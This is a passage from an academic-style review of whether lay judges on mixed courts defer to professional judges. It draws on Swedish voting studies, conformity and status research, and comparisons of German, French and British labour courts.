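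There is little direct evidence that professionals adjust in this way. Hans wrote in 2008 that nobody had systematically studied how the mere presence of lay people changes judges' thinking. Hans thought that judges who sit with colleagues in one case and with lay people in the next probably approach the two differently. The support for this view came from Samuel Sommers's research on diversity in juries and a study by Horowitz of public members on medical boards. Both suggest that people may think differently when they expect to deliberate in a mixed group, but neither shows a professional judge changing a proposal to suit lay colleagues.

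Indirect evidence is easier to find. When Japan added lay judges to its criminal courts in 2009, defence lawyers expected them to counteract the professionals' leaning towards the prosecution. The conviction rate stayed at 99 per cent, but Hans reports that prosecutors became extremely cautious and brought only strong cases to the new courts. If so, some people whom prosecutors would once have charged never stood trial, or faced a lesser charge, because of how lay judges might have voted. The conviction rate does not measure this kind of influence, so it could stay the same even if lay judges made a difference. There are similar hints from Germany. Some prosecutors reportedly ask for a second professional judge, and Machura describes presiding judges who invent reasons to postpone a case if they think they cannot work with the lay judges assigned to it.

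These examples show that some professionals plan around lay members, which would be odd if lay members always deferred. But while proposing a shorter sentence accepts lay influence, postponing a case or adding another professional avoids it. Professionals may also misjudge how lay members would respond, so a presiding judge could soften a proposal to satisfy objections that the lay judges would never have raised.

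### What would tell deference from agreement

The simplest step would be to have every member write down a verdict and a sentence before anyone speaks. Researchers could then see how often the members agreed from the start and, when they disagreed, who changed position. The American judges in Eisenberg and colleagues' study took the first part of this step by recording their verdicts before learning the jury's. Asking lay judges the one-person question after the decision would help show whether those who changed their votes had been convinced. Suppose a lay judge first favoured acquittal but voted to convict. If she would still acquit alone, she gave way without being convinced. If she would now convict alone, she has adopted the professional's view, though we wouldn't know why from her answer.

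Which cases produce disagreement may also help show whether lay members defer. People who judge for themselves should disagree most when the evidence is of middling strength, as American judges and juries did, whereas lay members who always defer should agree with the professional whatever the evidence. Disagreement concentrated in the middling cases would therefore suggest independent judgment, but its absence would not establish deference. Kim and colleagues found that the strength of the evidence had no systematic effect on agreement in Korea, although juries there plainly did disagree with judges.

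To find out why lay members change their minds, researchers need to control what they hear. Hans notes that researchers in Korea and Japan have already used mock courts to study how lay and professional judges talk to each other. In such a court, some lay members could hear only the presiding judge's conclusion, while others heard the arguments for it from someone whose status they did not know. If the conclusion alone changed as many votes as the arguments did, that would be strong evidence of deference. The presiding judge could also argue for a verdict based on a clear misstatement of a witness's testimony. Lay members who had followed the evidence would have grounds to object. Researchers could measure how far they relied on the judge's word by comparing the share who voted for the mistaken verdict with the share in a group that never heard the judge's opinion.

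## What happens to decisions when lay members are swapped or removed?

If lay judges always followed the professional judge, the choice of lay judges would not affect the decision. Researchers can test this in Sweden, where judges are assigned to cases almost at random. Political parties nominate the lay judges in proportion to their share of the local vote, so a lay judge's party gives researchers some indication of their outlook.

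### Different lay judges for similar cases

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, collected the records of 956 criminal cases that the Gothenburg District Court closed between 2009 and 2012. The sample included nearly all cases of murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and a random selection of simple assaults and threats. One professional judge and three lay judges decided each case with equal votes, and a conviction required three of the four votes. Because some cases had several defendants, there were 1,152 outcomes to compare.

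Court staff gave every lay judge about 15 dates for the coming year and put them in groups of three. On each date, the staff sent the first group on the list to the first courtroom, the second group to the second, and so on. Lay judges learned which case they had when they reached the courthouse. The staff also mixed men and women within each group, tried to mix political parties, and looked for experienced lay judges for murder and rape trials, so assignment was not fully random. The researchers therefore ran 40 statistical tests to check whether features of the case or defendant predicted who sat on it. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, the number expected by chance.

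A panel member from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that campaigns against immigration, made no difference to convictions overall. But for defendants with Arabic names, having one on the panel raised the share of charges that ended in conviction by 17 percentage points. A member of the Left Party, which describes itself as feminist, raised the share by 14 points when at least one victim was female, and had no significant effect when the victims were male. These figures exclude defendants who fully admitted the offence. Sweden Democrats also raised convictions of defendants under 21 by 16 points, which does not obviously follow from the party's programme.

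The researchers kept the 17- and 14-point figures in a later draft, and the published article, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019), reports the same pattern. The later draft also gives a 26-point rise for defendants with Arabic names, which is the difference between the effect on them (up 17 points) and the effect on everyone else (down 9 points, which could be chance).

The estimate for the Sweden Democrats is imprecise. They sat on the panel for only 101 of the 1,152 outcomes, and 22 per cent of defendants had Arabic names, so perhaps two dozen defendants with Arabic names had a Sweden Democrat on their panel. Courts convicted on about 81 per cent of charges when the defendant had not fully confessed. If defendants with Arabic names otherwise fared like the rest, a 17-point rise would have eliminated nearly all their acquittals. The true effect is probably smaller, though it is unlikely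 to be zero. The Left Party result is more reliable, since its members sat on the panel for 230 outcomes and about half of all cases had a female victim.

The Left Party's effect is the more surprising, because its supporters are less keen on harsh punishment than most Swedes, so a general attitude to crime would have made its lay judges acquit more often. Similarly, when women first joined English juries in 1921, the overall conviction rate hardly changed but convictions for sex offences rose sharply, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Courtroom Biases*, a summary of a research programme. An average over all cases can obscure a strong effect in the cases a new member cares about.

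Replacing one mainstream lay judge with another mattered much less. Lay judges from the Social Democrats and Moderates, the two largest parties, had no significant effect on convictions in general. They may have judged independently and agreed, or they may all have followed the professional judge. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, so its evidence against deference comes from the fifth of benches with a Left Party member and the roughly one-tenth with a Sweden Democrat.

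### Votes, persuasion and the wish for unanimity

In the Gothenburg records, at least one member dissented on the verdict or the sentence in only 8 per cent of outcomes. The professional judge dissented in about 3 per cent and a lay judge in about 5 per cent. The professional was therefore outvoted almost as often as a lay judge was, but the low overall rate could still mean that lay judges usually go along with the professional.

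The effects on verdicts are hard to reconcile with that reading. With four members and three votes needed to convict, one lay judge's vote decides the verdict only if exactly two of the other three want to convict. Someone then disagrees with the verdict whichever way that lay judge votes. If the Sweden Democrats' 17-point effect came from their votes alone, the members must have been split in at least 17 per cent of those cases. Yet only about 4 per cent of all cases had a recorded dissent on the verdict. Either the lay judges had persuaded one another, or some were hiding disagreement.

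Anwar and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by simulating a court whose lay judges did not influence one another. They estimated each lay judge's probability of voting for conviction from the judge's party and background and the features of the case, excluding the influence of colleagues. They then drew three votes at random from these probabilities, with a shared adjustment for all three lay judges on a case because strong evidence pushes everyone the same way. They added the professional judge's real vote, checked whether three members favoured conviction, and repeated this 500 times.

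About 20 per cent of the simulated cases had a split vote, five times the share in the real court. Lay judges in the real court were evidently changing their votes, but this did not necessarily change many verdicts. A Left Party member or a Sweden Democrat affected convictions nearly as much in the simulated court as in the real one, so most of the effect came from the member's own vote. The rest came from swaying a colleague's decisive vote.

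A second simulation tested how much of colleagues' apparent influence on lay judges could come from dissent aversion, the reluctance to record a disagreement. The researchers made four out of five split cases unanimous, to match the real records, and measured how far lay judges' votes still seemed to depend on their colleagues' parties. In the real court, sitting with a Left Party member increased a lay judge's rate of voting to convict by 13 percentage points in cases with a female victim. Dissent aversion could explain up to two-thirds of the Left Party's influence on colleagues and practically all of the Sweden Democrats'.

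| Measure from the simulations | Left Party member, female victim | Sweden Democrat, defendant with an Arabic name |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in convictions, real court | 14.2 points | 23.0 points |
| Rise in convictions, lay judges not influencing one another | 11.6 points | 21.7 points |
| Share of the rise due to swaying a decisive colleague | About 18% | Under 6% |
| Share of influence on colleagues' votes that was more than dissent aversion | At least a third | Almost none |

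The Sweden Democrats' effect is 23 points in this table rather than 17 because the table counts defendants convicted on at least one charge and uses a slightly smaller sample. The figures in the bottom row are minimums. When a colleague truly convinces a lone doubter, the verdict also becomes unanimous, and the simulation counts this as dissent aversion.

The exact shares depend on the method. In the later draft Anwar and colleagues dropped the simulation and used a statistical model that includes how a lay judge's colleagues actually voted. The model exaggerates the pull of unanimity, because it attributes to colleagues' influence some agreement that came from strong evidence. Even so, 15 to 30 per cent of the main effects on colleagues' votes remained. The published article says only that at least some of the influence consisted of genuine changes of opinion that affected outcomes. That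 conclusion seems safe. So does Randi Hjalmarsson's, in the University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges' political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases*, that the members' own votes accounted for most of the effect.

Lay judges sometimes influenced their colleagues in the opposite direction from their own politics. Lay judges who sat with a Left Party member were more likely to convict defendants with Arabic names, although that party is the friendliest to immigrants. The researchers suggest that these colleagues reacted against a view they disliked. The least experienced lay judges were the easiest to influence.

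These results concern lay judges' influence on one another. The simulation takes the professional's vote from the records, so if a lay judge had already persuaded the professional, it would attribute the result to the lay judge's own vote. It also cannot show how many centrist lay judges deferred to the professional. The study disproves the claim that lay judges merely follow the professional, but does not show how often they do.

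### Asylum appeals

A similar pattern appears in asylum appeals. Martén (2016), in *Essays on Politics, Law, and Economics*, examined 6,759 appeals against refusals by the Swedish Migration Board. The Migration Courts in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö decided these appeals between 2011 and 2013 after oral hearings. One professional judge and three lay judges heard each appeal, and the courts scheduled the lay judges well before anyone knew which cases would come up.

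The courts approved 21 per cent of the appeals. Martén compared other benches with those whose lay judges all came from the Social Democrats and the Moderates. The approval rate was about 4.5 percentage points lower when a Sweden Democrat sat, and 2.5 to 4 points higher when a member of the Left Party, the Greens or the Christian Democrats sat. These effects are smaller than those in Gothenburg, but they come from a much larger sample, and 4 points is about a fifth of the overall approval rate.

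At least one member dissented in 17 per cent of the appeals, about twice the Gothenburg rate. People who judge independently should disagree more in these cases, because many applicants lack documents and the decision often depends on whether the court believes their story. The dissents also followed party lines. Sweden Democrats dissented in about a quarter of the full approvals they took part in, while Left Party and Green lay judges dissented in around a fifth of the refusals.

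The lay judges outvoted the professional 185 times, in almost 3 per cent of cases. Nearly always, the professional wanted to refuse the appeal and all three lay judges wanted to approve it. The lay judges had to be unanimous because the professional has the casting vote in a tie. If Sweden Democrats on the bench had prevented all these defeats through their votes alone, the approval rate would have fallen by roughly 3 percentage points. The estimated fall is 4.5 points. The difference may be noise, or Sweden Democrats may also have changed colleagues' minds. Martén thinks voting power and deliberation are hard to separate in these data.

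Swedish government inquiries found it reassuring that lay judges rarely prevailed. According to Martén, a 1994 inquiry stressed that there was no evidence of party influence on lay judges, and a 2013 inquiry saw no problem in the few cases where they outvoted the judge. Neither conclusion follows from the vote counts, because lay judges can change results without outvoting anyone.

### Independent of the professional, but not of the party

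These Swedish lay judges were not "nodders" who simply deferred to the professional judge, but their independence seems to have come partly from their party's views, which may trouble defenders of lay judges. A man with an Arabic name was more likely to be convicted if the rota had put a Sweden Democrat on his case, and an asylum seeker's prospects depended on the parties of the three lay judges.

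Few of the Gothenburg lay judges can have been acting on party orders. About half had never sat on any other political committee, and the party that nominated each judge probably just reflected what the judge already believed. But in surveys that Martén cites, between 30 and 60 per cent of lay judges said their party's ideology influenced their work in court.

One reply to this worry is that Sweden lets parties nominate lay judges in proportion to their votes so that the courts will contain the public's range of values, and it would be odd to object when those values affect decisions. If only legal expertise mattered, the courts could use four professional judges. Professional judges also have personal leanings. Martén found that individual judges approved very different shares of asylum appeals, although the courts assigned cases to them at random.

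The reply is convincing for questions that the law leaves to judgement. Swedish asylum law, for example, allows a residence permit in "exceptionally distressing circumstances", and reasonable people will disagree about what counts. The reply is much weaker when the question is whether a particular man threw a punch. His name is not evidence that he did, and a lay judge who treats it as evidence is not exercising independent judgement.

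The Left Party's effect is harder to assess. Its lay judges may have been prejudiced against men accused of hurting women. They may also have corrected their colleagues' reluctance to believe female victims. Anwar and colleagues had no measure of the strength of the evidence, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which lay judges came closer to the right verdict. They do show that similar defendants were treated differently, which means some of the decisions were wrong.

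Anwar and colleagues discuss a government proposal to loosen lay judges' ties to political parties. It suggested that councils stop appointing lay judges directly after elections and that the state look into choosing some of them from outside the parties. The researchers point out that this would help only if it brought in people with different views. Someone hostile to immigrants can vote accordingly without belonging to a party, and neither the court nor a researcher would then know about their leanings. A larger and more mixed group of lay judges on each case would reduce the influence of any one member's views, but it would also cost more.

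### Taking the lay members away

Comparing lay judges with one another cannot show their combined influence. If every lay judge in a country were somewhat more lenient than the professionals, and by the same amount, replacing one with another would change nothing, and a study like the Gothenburg one would miss their influence entirely. To measure it, researchers need to compare courts with and without lay members. Governments have created courts without them, for instance by removing lay members from many British employment tribunals, but rarely in a way that allows a clean comparison.

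The most important recent case is France, where departmental criminal courts began work nationwide in January 2023 after a pilot that started in 2019. In these courts, five professional judges sitting without jurors try adults accused of crimes that carry 15 or 20 years in prison, mostly rapes. The mixed *cour d'assises* previously tried these cases, and it still tries the gravest crimes and repeat offenders.

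This division of work makes it hard to judge the effect of jurors by comparing courts with and without them. The courts with jurors now almost inevitably give longer sentences because they try the murder cases, and their acquittal rate reflects the evidence in those cases as much as the jurors' attitudes.

Comparing the new courts with the *cour d'assises* before the reform is better, but the cases changed as well. French prosecutors had often reduced rape charges to a lesser offence, partly to avoid a slow and expensive trial before jurors, and one aim of the reform was to make this less common. Suppose the old court tried 200 rape cases a year and acquitted in 10 per cent of them. The new court tries the same 200 and acquits in the same 20, but it also tries 100 cases that prosecutors would once have downgraded, many of them with confessions, and acquits in 4. Its acquittal rate is 24 out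 of 300, or 8 per cent, although removing the jurors changed no verdicts. If the additional cases had weak evidence instead, the rate would rise, also for reasons unrelated to the jurors' removal. Average sentences have the same problem, since the additional cases may be less serious.

Appeal rates are also hard to interpret. During the pilot, the parties appealed a smaller share of decisions from the new courts than from the *cour d'assises*. This could mean that people accepted judgments by professionals, as supporters of the reform can argue, but it could also reflect the less serious cases the new courts heard. Appeals from the new courts also went before jurors, which might have deterred defendants who feared a harsher sentence.

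The pilot offers a better test, because the new courts opened in some departments years before others. A researcher could compare changes in verdicts and sentences for the same offences in the early and late departments over the same period. The comparison would have to include rape cases that prosecutors had downgraded to a lesser charge. Otherwise, moving cases between courts could look like a change in how courts judge them. The comparison would still not isolate the jurors' effect exactly, because the reform replaced them with two more professionals.

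## Why do lay members defer, and does relevant expertise change it?

Lay judges in Gothenburg changed verdicts, so lay members don't always follow the professional, but many defer at least some of the time. They may believe the professional is more likely to be right, dislike being the only person to object, or be used to obeying people in authority. If lay members defer because they lack relevant knowledge, a court can appoint people who have it, as German labour courts do, but this will help less if they defer because holding out is unpleasant.

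### Status in small groups

Researchers on mixed courts often explain deference with status characteristics theory, which the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch set out in 1972. According to the theory, members of a small group with a shared task infer from the differences between them who will be most useful. The members expected to contribute most then speak more, receive more attention and prevail more often in disagreements. Lower-status members share these expectations and give way because they think this will help the group reach a good result, so a presiding judge can dominate a deliberation without trying to.

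Specific status comes from training or experience that bears directly on the task, while diffuse status comes from general characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, age and social class. Specific status usually counts for more. Suppose a 60-year-old surgeon sits as a lay judge beside a 35-year-old professional judge. Age favours the surgeon, but legal training favours the judge when the court considers which offence a punch amounts to. When the court discusses whether a fall could have caused the victim's injuries, the surgeon has the more relevant knowledge and, if the theory is right, the judge will listen.

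Diffuse status can lead people to defer even when it is irrelevant to the task. In a 1968 experiment, James Moore asked women at a junior college to judge ambiguous patterns, and controlled what each woman learned about her unseen partner's answers. The women changed their answers more often when they believed their partner was a Stanford student than when they believed she was a high school student.

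Sanja Kutnjak Ivković applied the theory to the Croatian survey of 1993. Both professional and lay judges regarded lay judges as less competent than professionals, and lay judges' comments were received less favourably, even by other lay judges. Ivković's *Ears of the Deaf* (2015) later compared the theory's predictions with the empirical studies of mixed courts. The Croatian answers fit the theory well, but they would look much the same if the lay judges' comments really had been less useful. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing reactions to the same comment when it comes from a lay judge and when it comes from a professional.

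The evidence on diffuse status is mixed. Respondents in Croatia thought that lay judges disagreed with the professional judge more in big cities than in small towns, and Kutnjak Ivković recommended narrowing the gap in education and occupational prestige between the members of a court. But in Machura's survey of German administrative courts, gender and formal education made no difference to whether lay judges got a dissenting opinion accepted. Younger lay judges succeeded more often than older ones, which is surprising if age brings status.

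Large new studies are hard to carry out. In Hungary, Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi (2018), in *Empirical Research into the Relationships between Professional and Lay Judges*, also started from status characteristics theory. They expected an informal hierarchy to discourage lay judges from taking part, despite their equal rights. According to *Hungarian mixed court without representativity*, the team had planned to survey about 5,000 lay judges, but the national court administration halted the work and later allowed only an online questionnaire, which 348 lay judges and 109 professionals answered.

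### Believing the expert and not wanting to stand out

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways a group can change someone's answer. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about the facts. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid their disapproval, and it can affect even someone who is sure the others are wrong. Status characteristics theory is mainly about informational influence, since members give way to the person they think most capable.

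Solomon Asch had already shown that group pressure can lead people to give plainly wrong answers. He asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working with Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in about a third of those rounds. They gave the wrong answer about 4 per cent of the time when one person contradicted them, 14 per cent when two did and 32 per cent when three did. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, students conformed about a quarter as often.

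Deutsch and Gerard varied this experiment to separate the two kinds of influence. Some participants sat in booths and answered anonymously by pressing a button. They conformed less but still conformed, so some had probably taken the others' answers as evidence. Conformity rose when the groups competed for a prize, and fell a great deal when participants wrote down their own answer before learning what the others thought. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader still found the basic effect when they repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 people. They reported in 2023 that participants gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. Participants also went along with the group on 38 per cent of political statements, which are closer to what lay judges have to decide than the length of a line.

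A lone dissenting lay judge faces two opponents on a three-member German court and three on a Swedish court. Asch's figures don't apply directly, because a court's questions seldom have an obvious answer and one of the opponents is an expert. Both differences should strengthen informational influence. Asch's finding about a single ally probably carries over, and it fits the anecdotal German evidence that lay judges need a common position to prevail.

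Experiments on advice suggest that people don't usually give up their own judgment when an adviser knows more. Participants make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people gave their own first estimate considerably more weight than the advice. Other experiments have found that people give expert advice more weight but rarely adopt it completely. A lay judge who abandons a view entirely is therefore probably responding to something besides the professional's expertise. But participants in these experiments make an estimate before seeing any advice, while a lay judge who hears the presiding judge's opinion first may never form a separate one.

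Interviews with labour court judges contain examples of both kinds of influence. Corby, Burgess and colleagues interviewed 147 lay judges and 30 professional judges in Germany, France and Britain for *Lay and Professional Judges in Europe's Labour Courts*. One British professional thought that half the lay members did not understand the difficult concepts in discrimination law, and described them as saying "I'm happy to go with you. I trust you". This is informational influence, and in some cases plain deference. Several British lay judges, by contrast, were uncomfortable in a minority and willing to join the majority once they had aired their views, which a professional judge called "crumbling".

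Some British lay judges said that others were reluctant to argue with the judge but that they themselves were not. People may notice deference more easily in colleagues than in themselves, which is another reason to be cautious about lay judges' accounts of their own independence.

Professional judges can also feel pressure to reach agreement. In a 1984 study of German labour courts by Hermann Brandstätter and colleagues, a presiding judge could experience the lack of a unanimous decision as a personal defeat. Some of Corby and colleagues' British interviewees said that certain judges spent a lot of time and effort trying to get everyone to agree. One lay judge said that about twenty years earlier a professional judge had bullied and threatened him to make him change his mind. He refused, and the professional never sat with him again.

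Legal training does not prevent deference either. Machura notes that an authoritarian presiding judge silences everyone on the court, including junior professional judges, whose careers depend on the presiding judge's goodwill. Lay judges have no judicial career to protect, so in that respect they are freer to object than junior professionals.

### Attitudes to authority

Some people may defer to almost anyone in charge. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used the term power distance for how far people accept that power is unequally distributed. Machura expected lay judges with a high power-distance orientation to accept what the presiding judge said, and those with a low one to feel entitled to a say.

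The results support this only in part. In the Frankfurt criminal court, lay judges with a high power-distance orientation took part in deliberations less often. In Bochum, the orientation had no significant effect on anything Machura measured. In the administrative courts, East German lay judges were more inclined to defer than West German ones, and deferential lay judges voiced dissenting opinions less often. The East Germans had grown up in a state that did not let citizens challenge the authorities in separate administrative courts. Still, Machura concluded that power distance was not a major influence and that most lay judges were not especially deferential.

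In the Frankfurt study, lay judges with a high power-distance orientation were more satisfied with their work than the others. The high satisfaction that German lay judges report in surveys is therefore not a sign that they think independently, and in some cases may be a sign that they don't.

When Norway replaced its juries with mixed courts, critics worried that lay members would hesitate to disagree with professional judges. Hans and colleagues report that Norwegian judges and prosecutors answered by pointing to the country's high level of social equality. There is no evidence on how often Norwegian lay members outvote the professionals, so nobody can yet say whether the judges and prosecutors were right.

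How the presiding judge behaves probably matters more than the lay judges' general attitudes. Administrative lay judges who felt accepted by the professionals, and who had enough opportunity to state their view, reported more success with dissenting opinions. Success may also have made them feel accepted, so the survey can't show which came first. On their latest day in court, 71 per cent felt that the presiding judge had treated them very fairly, but only 47 per cent said the same of the professional judges over their whole service.

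### "The appeal court will see it differently"

A professional judge can also tell a doubting lay judge that a higher court would overturn the decision. Machura, citing the legal sociologist Gerhard Struck, calls this a powerful argument. A lay judge may accept it without changing their mind about the case, because holding out would only waste the parties' time and money. Such a lay judge usually has to take the professional's word for what the appeal court would do, but is not deferring on whether the defendant is guilty.

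In some courts, the argument is weaker than it sounds. Appeals from the German *Schöffengericht* go to a chamber of the regional court that also has one professional and two lay judges. On a question such as whether a witness was believable, those lay judges might share the doubts of the lay judges at the trial. The professional's prediction deserves more trust on a point of law, and Machura reports that administrative lay judges don't vote against the law once the professionals have explained that it is clear.

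In Britain the higher courts have given the argument some force. *Employment tribunals should reach unanimous decisions*, in the journal Liability Risk and Insurance, describes a case in which two lay members outvoted the legally qualified chairman and ruled that an employer had dismissed someone unfairly. The Court of Appeal allowed an appeal and said that unanimous decisions were desirable, especially in unfair dismissal claims. Corby and colleagues cite the case among those in which higher courts told tribunals not to substitute their own judgment for the employer's.

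### Youth and commercial courts

If lay judges defer because others on the court have more relevant knowledge, those who have relevant knowledge should defer less. Germany's youth and commercial courts choose their lay judges for such knowledge. Machura (2016) points out in *Civil Justice* that a judge who specialises in an area of law still knows less about business practice than people who work in business. Similarly, in a dispute over rented farmland, lay judges from the farming community would know things that the professional judge does not.

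Machura's research on youth courts and Lindloh's study of commercial courts both found that professionals respect expert lay members more than other lay members. Even some opponents of lay participation approve of expert lay judges. When Hungary cut back its mixed criminal courts, it kept lay judges only in military and juvenile cases, where they could contribute special knowledge.

But lay judges can be respected without influencing decisions, and there is no count of how often those in youth courts change a decision compared with those in ordinary criminal courts. Lindloh describes commercial lay judges as active in hearings and deliberations, but they have also read the case files, which may help explain this. Machura suggests that prestigious occupations, such as company manager or social worker, make lay judges more accepted. Part of their standing may therefore be diffuse status, which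 they would have even in a case where their knowledge was useless.

### Labour courts in three countries

Labour courts provide a better test because their lay judges have relevant experience and usually a constituency. *The roles, resources and competencies of employee lay judges* (Burgess, Corby and colleagues, 2017) reports the larger project that Corby and colleagues' interviews came from. The countries differ in who sits, how lay judges get the post, and whether the law lets them use what they know.

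| | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One professional and two lay judges | Four lay judges; a professional joins only to break a tie | One professional and two lay judges, almost only in discrimination cases; otherwise the professional alone |
| How lay judges get the post | Unions and employers' associations nominate them | Employees and employers elected them until 2018; now nomination | They apply and go through interviews |
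| How often they sit | 4–6 days a year | Some sit several times a week | From no days to more than 20 a year |
| May they decide for themselves whether a dismissal was reasonable? | Yes | Yes | No, they may only check that it fell within a broad range |

German professional judges go straight from legal training into the judiciary, and they readily admitted to interviewers that they knew little about ordinary workplaces. One described asking a lay judge whether certain conduct justified summary dismissal. Another said that foremen and construction workers could contribute when a case depended on an employee's behaviour. Lay judges, for their part, accepted the professional's authority on law. The theory predicts this pattern because the higher-status member differs depending on the question before the court.

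Researchers who compared German and British courts concluded that professionals do not always dominate, and that their influence depends largely on how much workplace knowledge matters to the decision. German presiding judges know far more about each case than their lay colleagues, because they have studied the papers for weeks and tried to settle the dispute. In Britain, the judge and lay members often read the documents together. Yet workplace knowledge carried more weight in Germany, so lay judges' expertise seems to have mattered there even when they knew less about the case than the presiding judge.

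These conclusions come from hour-long interviews with volunteers, who are probably keener than the average judge. The results are also given in words such as "many" and "few" rather than exact counts, so readers can't compare rates across the three countries. An older German study by Brandstätter and colleagues (1984) is less encouraging. Professional labour judges said outright that lay judges were not equal partners, and the lay judges thought the professionals dominated because of their expertise.

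Decisions in German and British labour courts are overwhelmingly unanimous, and lay judges rarely outvote the professional. This is weak evidence of deference, because the lay judges can outvote the professional only if the one from the employers' side joins the one from the workers' side. If each voted for their own side, the professional would have the deciding vote in every case, but many decisions would then be split. Since most are unanimous, the lay judges evidently do not usually vote by side. Many interviewees explained the agreement by saying that three people who hear the same evidence usually reach the same view.

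French lay judges disagree openly much more often. Two employee judges and two employer judges hear each case without a professional judge, and in about a fifth of cases they cannot agree. A French interviewee described an employee camp and an employer camp that gradually work towards a solution. They may disagree more because there is no professional, because the number of members is even, or because they have stronger ties to the groups they come from. *Employees as judges in Europe's labour courts*, based on more than 100 interviews, gives some support to the last explanation. Many British and German employee judges said they had felt no conflict between defending workers and judging impartially, whereas in France the conflict was more common and lasted longer. An employee judge who resists the professional to avoid disappointing the union is still giving in to normative influence, but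 from the union instead of the panel.

### British employment tribunals

Britain has gradually reduced the role of lay members in employment tribunals since 1994, and in 2011 the government proposed that judges should normally hear unfair dismissal cases alone. While ministers were considering this, Susan Corby and Paul Latreille surveyed all the judges and lay members of the tribunals and of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law. According to the University of Greenwich's *The Role of Lay Members/Non-legal Members as Judges in Employment Rights Cases*, all the lay members who replied and 80 per cent of the tribunal judges thought lay members added value in unfair dismissal cases. But the judges' overall rating of the lay contribution was lukewarm, averaging 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 4.

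The change took effect in April 2012. The minister, Norman Lamb, acknowledged that the research supported keeping lay members but defended the change as a way to save money. Lay members now sit almost only on discrimination cases, where the questions are more legal and workplace norms matter less.

This allows a comparison within one country, because the lay members kept their experience but lost most of the cases where it was relevant. If specific status matters, their influence should have fallen. Many lay members told Corby and colleagues that they contributed less to discrimination cases than to dismissals, and one said she felt less empowered because the judges "really lead". Almost all the British judges interviewed thought lay members' experience was most useful in contested dismissals. Nearly all the judges could remember changing their minds on some point because of a lay member's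 workplace experience, but they described this as one instance in many years, and it had not necessarily changed the result.

However, the trade union law firm Thompsons reports that judges in an earlier survey, in 2011, ranked discrimination first among the cases in which lay members added value, and unfair dismissal second. About 190 tribunal judges answered that survey, compared with 12 in the later interviews, so it is the better guide to what judges thought at the time. The two groups may also have been answering different questions. A lay member may add value to a discrimination case by noticing how a remark would sound to an ordinary colleague, which is different from knowing how firms handle dismissals. The British interviews therefore support the theory less firmly than they seem to.

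Appeal decisions offer some evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Corby and Latreille analysed about 4,800 cases at the Employment Appeal Tribunal and adjusted for the characteristics of each case. Employees who appealed had a significantly better chance of winning before a judge alone than before a judge with lay members. If lay members always deferred, adding them should have made no difference. The result is surprising because appeals concern only points of law, on which lay members have the least status. Perhaps lay members were more reluctant than judges to overturn another tribunal's decision. But appeals were not assigned at random, and the cases that judges heard alone may have been stronger in ways the adjustment missed.

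*Tripartite adjudication* (Corby and Latreille, 2012) listed restrictions on the use of workplace experience among the things that had weakened the tribunals' legitimacy. British courts have said that tribunals should not choose lay members for a case on the basis of specialist knowledge, which might distract them from the evidence. By contrast, larger German labour courts have chambers for particular sectors, such as construction.

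The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, wants lay members to sit on the tribunals in all employment cases. When the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024) consulted on the composition of panels, lay members sent in the large majority of the responses. They know the work better than anyone except the judges, but they have an interest in keeping their role.

### Why experts still look up to the professional

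Lay members seem to defer less on questions where they have relevant expertise, but not on other questions. Part of the reason may be that every case ends in a legal judgment, so legal knowledge is always relevant, while a lay judge's knowledge of building sites helps only in some cases. A German employer lay judge told Corby and colleagues that the professional has "the decisive opinion" and can then bring about agreement. If this explanation is right, lay members will lose influence as the law grows more technical, which Corby and colleagues expect.

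Practice and training evidently do not remove the difference in status between French lay judges and professionals, at least when a professional is in the room. The lay judges decide most cases without a professional, write the judgments with help from a clerk and are entitled to six weeks' training in each five-year term. Some sit more often than the professionals who come to break ties. Yet Laurent Willemez found that many felt strongly that they lacked legitimacy compared with people who had law degrees. One lay judge told Corby and colleagues that when he opened the labour code during a hearing to check a point, the professional told him there was no need, because "my interpretation is the correct one". He found this offensive but did not answer.

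The theory also does little to explain why people with the same status behave so differently. German professional judges said that lay judges who had served on works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, were more willing to argue. More than half of the German labour lay judges in a 2018 survey were serving or had served on such a council or its public-sector equivalent. Council members may have learned to stand up to authority through years of negotiating with managers, or assertive people may be more likely to seek election.

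Nobody has isolated the effect of expertise, because expert lay judges also tend to have more prestigious jobs, better access to the case papers or backing from an organisation. Germany's specialised labour chambers could provide a fairer comparison. A construction worker who hears a construction case in Berlin and one who hears a retail case elsewhere have the same occupation and are backed by the same kind of union, but only the first has direct knowledge of the workplace in dispute. Researchers could compare how often the two change their minds during deliberation.

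## What do the chair, the case file and the voting rules leave to lay members?

Even lay judges who are willing to argue can argue only about what reaches them. In a German mixed court, the professional judge largely decides what that is, because the same person prepares and runs the trial, leads the deliberation and writes the judgment. This is agenda control, the power over which cases, information, questions and options reach a panel and over how its decision is written up. The voting rules give lay judges some power in return, at least on paper, because the professionals in a German criminal court with lay judges cannot convict anyone without at least one lay vote.

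### Before the trial

Most German defendants never come before a lay judge. If the prosecutor expects a sentence below two years, a professional judge usually hears the case alone. Rönnau's 2016 Tokyo lecture, *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System*, puts the share of cases that go to single judges at roughly 70 per cent. Lay judges took part in 137,615 of the 730,956 criminal proceedings completed in 2014, or about 19 per cent. That is higher than the 11 per cent for local courts alone because regional courts use lay judges in all their first trials and appeals.

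By the time the lay judges arrive, the presiding judge has read the file, formed a theory of what happened and planned the hearing to test it. Suppose the file on the accused burglar contains a police note that the neighbour could not at first describe the man's face. The presiding judge can choose whether to ask the neighbour about this, but the lay judges don't know there is anything to ask.

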